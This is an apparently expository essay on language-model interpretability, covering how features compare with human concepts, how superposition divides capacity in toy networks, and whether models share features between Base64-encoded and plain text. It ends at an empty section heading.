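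In more careful measurements by Elhage and colleagues, people spent a minute or two on each randomly chosen neuron. They found a plausible explanation for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, but for only 42% in the 64-layer model. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise. Elhage and colleagues also consider whether some neurons represent "alien features", which are real units of the model's computation that people struggle to understand, but they doubt that this explains most puzzling neurons. For example, an image-model neuron that responds to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars could reflect some deep similarity between them, but it more likely combines unrelated features.

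### Reasons to expect agreement

Two hypotheses predict that models will largely end up with concepts like ours. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, proposed the first, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that most of the detail inside a system makes no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. The molecules in a tank of gas move in countless ways, but someone outside the tank can predict nearly everything of interest from the temperature, pressure and volume. Wentworth adds that many different kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and that everyday human concepts, such as "tree", are summaries of this sort. If he is right, a model trained only to predict should acquire a concept of trees close to ours.

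Wentworth claims only that most physical systems can be summarised briefly, which allows for exceptions such as a cryptographic key encoded in Base64. If one character changes, the key stops working, so the computer that uses it needs the whole key.

A more serious problem is that a learner's summaries depend on its surroundings. A language model's surroundings are tokens, and how its tokeniser splits text affects every document it processes. Two models with the same tokeniser can therefore both learn a category for lone digits in Base64 that people don't have. It is also doubtful that all human concepts summarise the physical world. A weed, for example, is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, which can't be determined from the plant alone.

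A defender of the hypothesis can reply that people write about weeds, so a model trained on their writing will learn the concept anyway. The lone-digit feature isn't a counterexample either, because the hypothesis implies that human concepts will be among a model's categories and does not rule out others. This defence is fair, but it makes the hypothesis less useful to a researcher who has a single dictionary feature and wants to know whether it matches a human concept.

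Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as images and text, are converging on a shared representation of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect this:

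- Every task a model has to perform rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer representations will serve many tasks than will serve a few. Predicting all kinds of text amounts to a very large number of tasks.
- A larger model can come closer to the best possible solution, so two large models are more likely to arrive at the same one.
- Training favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger models, which narrows the choice further.

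There is evidence that models are converging. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites findings that vision and language models measure distances between items more similarly as they get larger, and that the middle layers of language models place sentences with the same meaning in different languages near one another. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* reports that people also judge similarity in much the same way from pictures as from language, and that models built on large language models account for those judgements best.

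However, agreement between image and text models was small in absolute terms. In Huh and colleagues' main comparison, the best pairs of models shared about 16% of an item's nearest neighbours, and they left open whether this was strong agreement with noise or weak agreement.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), which tested only language models, qualifies the role of size. The researchers studied 23 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts that emphasised, for instance, a typical situation or the feelings a word evokes, and recorded how each change of prompt moved the word's activation. Every word moved in its own direction, so no single fixed point or arrow represents a concept. But the pattern of movements was similar from model to model. The researchers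 used the words that moved alike in one model to predict the movements of unseen words in another better than chance.

Hu and colleagues then compared models with the most capable one in the set. Similarity to that model correlated at 0.78 with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but at only 0.31 with its size, too weak to distinguish from no correlation. They caution that more capable models may also have better training data. Overlap in data is a general problem for the Platonic hypothesis. Most developers use similar designs and train on much the same web pages, so their models can agree even where they are wrong.

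Finding the same feature in two models is little evidence that people share the category. The PLOS feature closely matches one in Bricken and colleagues' second model, with a correlation of 0.98. The main Base64 feature recurs there too, but the category that recurs is Base64 without the lone digits. Both features probably recur because the models had the same data and tokeniser, and so the same opportunities to reduce loss.

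### Comparisons with human categories

Psychologists have measured human categories for decades, so researchers can compare them directly with a model's. Because these comparisons start from everyday things that people already have words for, they can show whether a model has our categories but are unlikely to reveal one like "lone digit in Base64".

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic studies from the 1970s in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories and rated how typical each item was (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). They took the activations of more than 40 models for the same words, used an algorithm to group words with nearby activations into as many clusters as people had categories, and compared the two groupings. A score of 1 means the groupings match exactly, and a score of about 0 means they agree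 no more than by chance. The models averaged about 0.45 with their input activations and reached about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a model from 2018 with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as models a hundred times larger.

Models matched people much less closely on how typical each member of a category is. Shani and colleagues ranked words such as "robin" and "penguin" by how close a model places them to "bird", then compared that order with people's typicality ratings. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, most models scored below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best matched the ratings less well than the input layer did.

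Shani and colleagues explain the difference by saying that models compress more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping of items X into clusters C by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre)

The score is the sum of two terms. The first is the number of bits that knowing an item's cluster provides about which item it is. Sorting eight items into two groups of four gives one bit. The second term measures how spread out each cluster is. A lower total means a more efficient grouping, and clusters derived from the models always scored lower than human categories.

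This result is weaker than it looks because the distances come from the model's own activations, and the clustering algorithm minimizes those same distances. Human categories were therefore bound to do badly on that term. They can look very efficient when measured against what people need to communicate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* cites work showing that the kinship terms of different languages strike a near-optimal balance between simplicity and informativeness. The weak match on typicality is independent of the efficiency argument, but it assumes that distance between activations is the right way to look for typicality.

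Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measuring the similarity of two words by how many dictionary features they share. Their main results come from Google's very small Gemma 3 270M, with a dictionary of about 16,000 units. Shared features recovered human categories no better than raw activations did, and their correlation with typicality was near zero for most categories. The shared features followed the model's own similarities more closely than human ones.

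Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to nouns in 200 sequences of phrases and found that some of the noun's features switched off as the description grew, to an extent that people would not predict from the change in meaning. If features behaved like human concepts, "yellow shovel" would keep the features of "shovel" and add some for yellow. A feature that people can label in isolation may not combine with others the way the words in its label do.

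Models appear to match human concepts better when researchers ask them questions instead of examining their activations. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used a task in which the participant sees three objects and picks the odd one out. They had 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, covering 1,854 objects, and collected the same number from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and from Gemini Pro Vision, which saw pictures. For people and for each model, they then used a statistical method to assign every object 66 numbers that predicted the choices. Each number scores the object on one dimension, such as how food-related it is.

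Of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular shapes that the models mostly lacked. The models had dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, where people had broader ones. Gemini had a dimension for insects, where people had separate ones for animals and for disgusting things.

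ChatGPT-3.5's match may be partly due to the descriptions, which came from dictionary-style sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia, since a definition usually begins by stating what kind of thing an object is. Both models are also several generations old. But the missing colours fit a broader result. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Models trained on text alone matched people on the aspects of a concept that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do.

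A model's answers can match human similarity judgments more closely than its activations do. Du and colleagues compared both in Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts images. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with the human ones at 0.70, while distances between its activations correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were close, at 0.51 and 0.49. Shani and colleagues' low typicality scores may therefore understate what some models can do with a concept, though they remain relevant to anyone who reads a model's activations.

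Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, gave a similar task to 77 open models, with 128 objects and 35,000 questions per model. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were among the closest to people, and the number of weights made little difference. This may be partly because models that follow instructions are better at answering the questions. But instruction tuning, unlike next-token prediction on web text, also trains a model on examples of how people want it to respond, so part of the resemblance to human judgement may come from that training.

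## How much capacity Base64 takes

Recognising Base64 helps a model predict text, but so does making many other distinctions, and each layer has a fixed number of dimensions to represent them. The MLP layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512. A feature's capacity is the share of a layer's dimensions it takes up. Most of what researchers know about how training divides capacity comes from networks small enough to analyse completely.

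### A network with fewer dimensions than features

Elhage and colleagues studied a network that does nothing except store features and read them back. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into h, which has only m numbers, and then rebuilds it as x′:

```
h  = Wx
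x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

W is a grid of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. To recover feature i, the network measures how far h extends along Wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. This network represents the language model, not the sparse autoencoder.

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

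The researchers set Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, by hand. Language models have no such setting, and the nearest equivalent is how much a feature improves the model's predictions.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The first feature's direction is 1, the second's is −1, and b is zero. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then h is 0.8. The two readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the negative one into zero, so the network rebuilds the input exactly. The same is true when only the second feature is present. When both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0. Both values are wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two inputs.

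The alternative is to drop the second feature and keep the dimension for the first. Dropping it costs I₂/3 on average each time the second feature appears, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Sharing costs (I₁ + I₂)/6 each time the two appear together, because the average square of the smaller of two such numbers is 1/6. Write q for the fraction of the second feature's appearances in which the first is also present. Sharing then beats dropping when

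q < 2I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

If the two features are equally important, this holds unless they always appear together. If the second has a hundredth of the importance of the first, q must be below about 0.02. A minor feature can therefore be represented alongside a major one if the major one is nearly always absent when the minor one appears. A nonzero b shifts the threshold somewhat.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and the chance that each feature appears from 100% down to 1%. Each network stored only the first feature, only the second, or both as opposites. The switch from one outcome to another was abrupt. Without the ReLU step, storing more features than dimensions never helps, however rare the features are.

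### How training divides the dimensions

With more features, the arrangements become more varied, and Elhage and colleagues needed a way to say what fraction of a dimension a feature has. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, which is close to zero if the network has dropped the feature. The denominator adds up how far every feature's direction, including its own, extends along that line. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others scores 1.

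For an opposed pair of length-one directions, and for five such directions spaced evenly around a circle like the corners of a pentagon, the sums are:

```
opposed pair   1 / (1² + (−1)²)                  = 1/2
pentagon       1 / (1² + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²)  = 1/2.5 = 2/5
```

The 0.31 and 0.81 are the absolute values of the cosines of 72 and 144 degrees, the angles between one corner of the pentagon and the other four. Each feature takes up half a dimension in a pair and 2/5 of a dimension in a pentagon, so the pair fills exactly one dimension and the pentagon exactly two. The pentagon fits in more features per dimension, but whenever a feature is active, its two nearest neighbours also seem faintly active. The network can remove this false signal with a slightly negative b and use longer directions to make up for what b subtracts from the true signal.

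When Elhage and colleagues gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each feature's share of a dimension tended to fall near one of a few fractions, including 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each of which corresponds to a regular shape. They suspected that this pattern is partly a quirk of the toy model. The effect of making one feature different from the rest seems more likely to carry over to real models. Starting from a pentagon of five features, they made one feature more frequent, and the other four directions moved away from it, giving it more room. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Past a certain point, the network stopped representing the rare feature, and the remaining four formed two opposed pairs.

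Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, used the same measure, proved that the shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and derived a general rule for dividing them. Suppose that moving a sliver of capacity from one feature to another would lower the loss. Then the current division is not the best one. At the best division, an extra sliver must be worth the same amount, r, to every feature that shares its dimensions:

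```
Cᵢ = 0        an extra sliver is worth r or less
0 < Cᵢ < 1    an extra sliver is worth exactly r
Cᵢ = 1        the last sliver is worth r or more
```

Here Cᵢ is the capacity of feature i. The rule depends on the value of adding a little more capacity, which can be small even for a very useful feature. It describes the best possible division of capacity, which training may not reach.

Scherlis and colleagues also solved one case exactly, a network that computes a weighted sum of squares. In their solution, k measures how rare the features are. If every feature is present on a fraction p of inputs and equally strong each time, k is 1/p. A feature gets its own dimension if its weight in the sum, v, is above a threshold r, and the network drops it if v is below 2r/(k − 1). Features with weights between these thresholds share dimensions. When features are present half the time, k is 2 and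 none share. When they are present on 1% of inputs, k is 100 and features share over a roughly fifty-fold range of weights. At one input in 10,000, the range is about five-thousand-fold.

It is harder to establish where real models stand. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks on features whose frequencies fall off steeply, as word frequencies do, and varied how strongly training shrinks the weights. With strong shrinkage, the network gave directions to only the most frequent features and dropped the rest. With the opposite setting, which pulls each direction towards length one, nearly every feature got a direction. The frequent features had longer directions that overlapped little, and the rare ones had shorter directions that overlapped more.

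Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the last weight matrix, which turns the final activation into logits. The average squared overlap between directions was about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as in their toy networks when nearly every feature had a direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap would be about 1/64. If the same holds for features inside the model, a rare feature such as Base64 is more likely to be slightly blurred by overlap with other features than to be missing. But tokens are the easiest features to count, and no one has shown that categories of text behave like them.

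In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect over 100 features from a handful of neurons in the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Features in early layers, such as two-word phrases like "social security", were spread over several neurons that each also responded to many other features. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as Python code, although the researchers did not think they could prove this. The features they tested included programming languages and LaTeX but not Base64.

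### Why Base64 can share cheaply

Because Base64 is rare, a feature for it improves few predictions, so giving it more capacity helps the model less. The feature also seldom interferes with others, so it can work well with a small share of capacity.

The capacity Base64 takes depends less on how often it appears than on which features appear with it. In the two-feature case, the deciding quantity was q, the fraction of one feature's appearances in which the other is also present. A feature for clauses about music is unlikely to be active in the middle of an encoded photograph, so q is close to zero. Putting Base64 on the same line as the music feature therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the music feature is far more important.

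Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of co-occurrence directly. In some of their toy networks, certain features never appeared together, and in others, certain features always did. Features that never appeared together tended to share a line, usually pointing in opposite directions. Features that always appeared together were perpendicular when there was enough room. With less room, their directions were close together, and with even less, the network represented only their sum, along a single direction.

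By this reasoning, a Base64 direction should overlap with features of prose but not with other features active inside encoded strings, which might include ones for HTML, very long lines and the security certificate that the string belongs to. A researcher who looked only at activations from Base64 text would then see a few well-separated directions and no sign that prose uses the same dimensions for other things. Elhage and colleagues found such a pattern in a larger toy network, where the features within each co-occurring group were nearly perpendicular even though many features across the network overlapped.

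In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the feature for Base64 letters and the feature for lone Base64 digits point in similar directions because both raise the scores of Base64 fragments. The toy results suggest that they should point in opposite directions, since they seldom fire on the same token, but each feature in the toy networks had its own output. The researchers conjecture that a model packs families of features with similar effects very tightly.

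### What recognising Base64 is worth

A random Base64 character carries six bits (log₂ 64). Encrypted data and compressed images look almost random, so no model, whatever its size, can get its loss on them much below six bits a character. A model reduces its loss on such text by recognising the format, which lets it predict that the next token will be a Base64 fragment, but not which one.

Suppose again that "zf" makes up one in a million tokens of ordinary text. A model that treats the string as ordinary text has a loss of about 20 bits on it. A model that has recognised Base64 spreads its probability evenly over the 4,096 possible pairs of characters and has a loss of 12 bits. Recognising Base64 therefore lowers the loss by eight bits, and the other 12 cannot be removed. Bricken and colleagues' proxy for Base64 also measures this reduction.

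Multiplying the saving per token by the share of tokens it applies to lets us compare Base64 with other categories. Nobody has published these figures for a real model, so the ones below are illustrative. The share for Base64 is close to the firing rate of the Llama 3.1 unit labelled as detecting long encoded sequences. As an everyday concept, we can take beekeeping and assume that one token in 100,000 comes from a passage about it, and that knowing the subject saves half a bit on each of those tokens.

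| Distinction | Bits saved each time | Share of tokens | Bits saved per token of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 or ordinary text | 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0008 |
| Lone digit within Base64 | 0.25 | 1 in 45,000 | 0.0000055 |
| Beekeeping or other subjects | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000005 |

On these numbers, recognising Base64 is worth 160 times as much as recognising beekeeping, and the lone-digit distinction is worth slightly more than beekeeping. About 11% of the characters in a random Base64 string are digits with no digit on either side, so at two characters per token, roughly 22% of Base64 tokens contain one. Changing the assumptions by a factor of ten either way could reorder the last two rows, but Base64 would stay well ahead.

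A group of four Base64 characters that encodes ASCII carries at least three bits less information than a random group. A model that could identify encoded text and keep track of the groups would therefore save at least another 1.5 bits on a two-character token, and more by learning which letters are common. Those 1.5 bits are six times the saving on a lone digit, which may be why a feature for encoded text was worth learning.

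The eight-bit figure overstates what a Base64 feature contributes by itself. A model can predict that fragments follow fragments from statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens, without using the MLP. The feature contributes only the remainder, on tokens such as "fr" that could belong to Base64 or other text.

A large gain also doesn't imply a large capacity. Under Scherlis and colleagues' rule, a feature's capacity depends on how much a little more would help. Whether a string is Base64 is nearly a yes-or-no question, so a model can answer it correctly almost every time even from a somewhat noisy direction. A small fraction of a dimension may therefore provide nearly all of the eight bits. A category with many fine gradations, such as the subject of a passage, could keep benefiting from extra capacity for much longer.

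### Whether encoded data displaces useful knowledge

Developers worry about how many facts a model can store in its weights, a kind of capacity related to, but different from, the division of dimensions among features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured it by training models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and three other facts, all drawn at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits the facts contained. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about two bits per weight, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about one.

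A random Base64 string of 1,000 characters contains 6,000 bits. At one bit per weight, memorising it would take 6,000 weights. A model would learn to do this only if the same string appeared many times in its training data, as a popular icon embedded in thousands of web pages might.

Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk. Seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models learned almost nothing about these people. With each useful fact repeated 100 times, as before, they also stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. Longer training narrowed the gap, but even after 1,000 repetitions, the models stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free models had after 100. Junk that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm.

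Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the 20-fold loss in capacity to about two-fold, and with 300 repetitions the loss disappeared. In real training data, a web address at the start of a page could serve the same purpose. No one needs to label the good sources, because the model learns during training which markers come before facts that recur. Allen-Zhu and Li add that marking the junk also works, though they think it impractical because junk comes from many websites.

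The useless biographies in the biography experiments used the same sentences as the useful ones, so nothing in the text distinguished them. Base64 is recognisable after a few characters, which makes it more like junk that carries its own marker. A Base64 feature may therefore help to limit the damage that encoded data would otherwise do. This is an inference from those experiments, and nobody has tested it with Base64.

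Experiments with easily recognisable noise support the same conclusion. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2-sized models on web text mixed with strings of random tokens. When noise made up 5% of the training data, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. The loss on the noise fell very slowly during training.

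Ru and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and tested them on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained on clean text and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% random noise. Another model, whose noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, had a lower loss on clean text than its counterpart with evenly spread noise, but its accuracy was only 69.8%. Loss on clean text therefore doesn't fully measure the effect of noise. Allen-Zhu and Li found a drop in the number of facts a model stores, which neither this loss nor these tasks measure.

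Many developers remove encoded data before training. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of source code that excludes any file with an encoded run of more than 1,024 characters, or with encoded data making up more than half of it. *OpenCoder* (2024), on another family of code models, treats long strings such as Base64 as a sign of "meaningless content". *Zyda* (2024), a text collection, excludes documents full of cryptographic strings, along with other kinds of clutter. Its filters removed the most from scientific papers and from the Pile, on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model. Representing Base64 is less useful to a model trained on filtered text, so the capacity models give the format probably varies from one developer to another.

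### Dictionary units and model dimensions

Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries contain more Base64 units, but this does not show that the model devotes a great deal of room to Base64. All their dictionaries describe the same 512 neurons of the same trained model, so the model's division of its dimensions stayed the same as the number of units changed.

The months of the year illustrate the difference. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) examined activations in Mistral-7B, an open model, where the months form a ring in calendar order. A ring lies in a plane, so it needs two dimensions. Yet 77 units in a standard dictionary met their test for responding to month names, compared with eight in a dictionary whose units are small groups of directions.

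Such numbers are easy to reach. A circle spans only two dimensions, but a dictionary that uses one unit at a time needs 63 units to rebuild any point on it to within 5% of the radius. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more and more units. There is no evidence that Base64 forms a circle, but any count of units could likewise overstate the number of dimensions involved.

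Similar directions also take up less capacity than the same number of orthogonal ones. Suppose that three Base64 units each have a cosine of 0.9 with the other two and overlap with nothing else. Each then has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.81), or 0.38, and the three together take 1.15 dimensions. A single Base64 unit with no overlap would take one dimension, so splitting it into three adds only 0.15 to the total, even though each unit's share falls by more than half.

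No one appears to have measured what share of a real model's dimensions Base64 takes up, but the one-layer model allows a crude estimate. Of the 4,096 units in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired and 292 fired on less than one token in a million, which leaves 3,636. If these shared the 512 neurons equally, each would have 0.14 of a dimension, and the three Base64 units together would have 0.42, or less than 0.1% of the layer. Under the allocation rule the shares are probably unequal, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

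One could measure the capacity Base64 takes by adding up the dimensionality of all the Base64 units in a dictionary, since this total depends much less on splitting than the number of units does. But the denominator of Dᵢ runs over every feature of the model, and nobody has a complete list of those. If a dictionary stands in for the list, the denominator omits any overlap with features missing from the dictionary, so Base64 appears to take up more capacity than it does.

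## Whether encoded and plain text share features

The Base64 features described so far represent how a string is written. A model that can also read the string needs features for what the message is about, which it may already have learned from ordinary text.

### Format features and content features

A format feature is active because of the form that text takes, such as Base64, French or HTML. A content feature is active because of what the text is about, such as Finland. *LLMs Understand Base64*, a blog post from 2024, gives an example that involves both. In Base64, the question "What is the capital of Finland?" looks like this, with spaces added between the groups of four characters and underscores standing for spaces in the message:

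```
V2hh  dCBp  cyB0  aGUg  Y2Fw  aXRh  bCBv  ZiBG  aW5s  YW5k  Pw==
Wha   t_i   s_t   he_   cap   ita   l_o   f_F   inl   and   ?
```

Chatbots usually answer the encoded question as readily as the plain one, though they sometimes reply in Base64 or only decode it.

Training doesn't require a model to use the same Finland feature for a question in English and its Base64 encoding. The model could have a separate feature for Finland in Base64, much as Bricken and colleagues' model has separate features for "the" in algebra and in machine learning, and still answer "Helsinki". People would expect one Finland feature that is active for both strings, and a Base64 feature that is active only for the encoded one, because a person who decodes the string ends up with the same question as someone who reads it in English.

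The Base64 features in that one-layer model all seem to be format features. Even the feature for encoded ASCII text responds regardless of what the text is about. The model has only one MLP layer, so no later layer could use a decoded word.

### What decoding takes

Each character of the message depends on two neighbouring Base64 characters and on their place in the group of four:

```
message character 1    6 bits of Base64 character 1 + 2 bits of character 2
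message character 2    4 bits of Base64 character 2 + 4 bits of character 3
message character 3    2 bits of Base64 character 3 + 6 bits of character 4
```

A model could decode any Base64 string with a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 character pairs for each of the three bytes in a group, or 12,288 entries in all. A table of whole four-character groups would need 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, entries, although a small fraction of those would cover most English text.

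To use the table of pairs, the model must identify where each group begins. At the start of a group, "YW" decodes to the letter a. In the middle it decodes to 133, which is outside ASCII, and at the end to 22, a control code that hardly ever occurs in text.

Token boundaries don't always match Base64's four-character groups. Suppose the tokeniser cuts "ZiBGaW5sYW5k", which encodes "f Finland", into "ZiB", "GaW", "5", "sYW" and "5k". The F depends on the characters B and G, which are in different tokens, and "GaW" contains the end of one group and the start of the next. To find where each group starts, the model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the string began, or work out which alignment produces sensible text. If it gets the alignment wrong, everything after that point decodes to gibberish.

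Long addition poses a similar problem. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, as GPT-4's does, so the columns of two numbers may not line up. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds evidence that this contributes to GPT-5's alignment errors. However, models with single-digit tokens made more of these errors overall, so this grouping is not the only cause.

After decoding the letters, the model still has to join "F", "inl" and "and" into a word before a feature for Finland can be active. Early layers of ordinary models join the pieces of words that the tokeniser has split. *ALICE* (2025), which describes a transformer built to solve substitution ciphers, found that the earliest layers recovered letters and later layers formed words.

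Each of these steps depends on the result of the previous one, so a model that reads Base64 this way should need several layers before the meaning is available. It could skip these steps for very common strings by memorising what they stand for. For example, many encoded web addresses start with "aHR0cHM6", which stands for "https:".

### How well models encode and decode

*Base64Bench* (2025) tested models on 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words and web addresses to imitation security keys. The models had to encode and decode each string without tools, and with little or no written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a perfect answer 75.9% of the time, compared with 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65.8% for GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6% when answers at least 95% similar to the correct one also counted.

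Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42% of random strings about 130 characters long and perfectly decoded 58%. It can't have memorised these strings, so it must have learned something close to the general rule. The smallest models handled common words but failed on random strings, which suggests that they rely mostly on memory. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) tested more recent models on short Base64 messages. Claude recovered 86 of 87, and GPT and Gemini recovered all 87.

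These scores don't show that a model represents the meaning of an encoded string before decoding it. To write out the decoded text, the model needs only the next few letters at each step. Once it has written "What is the capital of Finland?", the usual content features will be active on the plain English, whether or not they also respond to Base64. Answering "Helsinki" without writing out the question first is a stricter test, because the model has to identify Finland from the encoded characters.

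Llama 3.1 8B, whose dictionaries contain the units labelled Base64, was among the weakest models in Base64Bench. In *Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Gross, Kaya and colleagues (2025) asked it to write 15 common words in Base64, once from the word itself and once from a definition. It got none of the 30 right, while Gemma 2 9B got 16, Qwen 3 8B got one and GPT-5 got all 30. The Base64 units in Llama are therefore probably format features, and Llama 3.1 8B is a poor model for finding content features that encoded and plain text share.

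### Pictures, languages and speech

Researchers have found features that respond to the same content across formats other than Base64. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with smiley faces drawn both as ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into a picture, and in SVG, a code that draws images from shapes and coordinates. The researchers removed any comments that named the parts of the face. One dictionary feature from a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku was active on the eyes in both drawings, and also on prose about eyes in several languages.

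The feature depends on context. An "@" activates it below the top lines of an ASCII head, but not on its own. In SVG, a small circle activates it only if the code has already drawn a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the rest of the face in the code, the feature switched off. Context can also mislead the model. In a dog drawn by the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar after the researchers moved the real mouth further away in the code.

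The researchers suppressed a feature that activates before the word "smile" and asked Sonnet 4.5 to draw a face similar to an SVG smiley. The model drew a frown. Suppressing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown.

Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The researchers found some shared features, but they did not measure what proportion of features the formats share, or study how the model gets from characters to the idea of an eye. That process is probably different for Base64, where one wrong character can change a letter, whereas a model can guess that a circle is an eye from what surrounds it, without any exact calculation.

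Researchers measured feature sharing across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of 27 features that they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential for all three. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.

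The researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different alphabets. A larger model may therefore share more features between Base64 and English too. But French and Chinese words are common enough in training text for a model to learn their meanings directly, whereas most words rarely appear in Base64, and those appearances are split among three encoded forms.

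Speech is closer to Base64 in that a model has to recover words from units that mean little by themselves. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models whose vocabulary includes both text tokens and tokens for short stretches of sound. Their training data included sentences that switched between speech and text partway through. The models were trained only to predict the next token, not to transcribe.

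The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped at that layer. When a model based on Llama 3.2 3B was given speech, speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 2 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28.

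The text tokens often matched the spoken word. In the same model, the correct word was among the top ten at some layer about 62% of the time, far more often than other words of similar frequency. A simple classifier trained on the activations identified the word over 80% of the time. Some of the logit lens's errors resembled mishearings, such as "line" for "lime" and "pack" for the beginning of "Pakistan".

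This result depended on how the model was trained. Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of Llama. The logit lens recovered 49% of words when they started from a model already trained on text and included a moderate share of mixed sentences, under 4% when they left out the mixed sentences, and about 2% when they started from random weights. If Base64 is similar, the amount of it in the training data may matter less than how often an encoded message appears next to its plain version, as in a programming tutorial.

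Sternberg and colleagues show that text can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. The best evidence for caution comes from models that accept images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin et al. (2025) found that these models use largely separate parts to process image and text versions of the same task. Image representations came to resemble text representations only in the later layers, too late to help much with the rest of the task. Copying these later representations into earlier layers reduced the performance gap between images and text by a third on average. Similarly, a model could decode "Finland" from Base64 but activate the right feature too late to find the capital.

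### Encoded words inside a model

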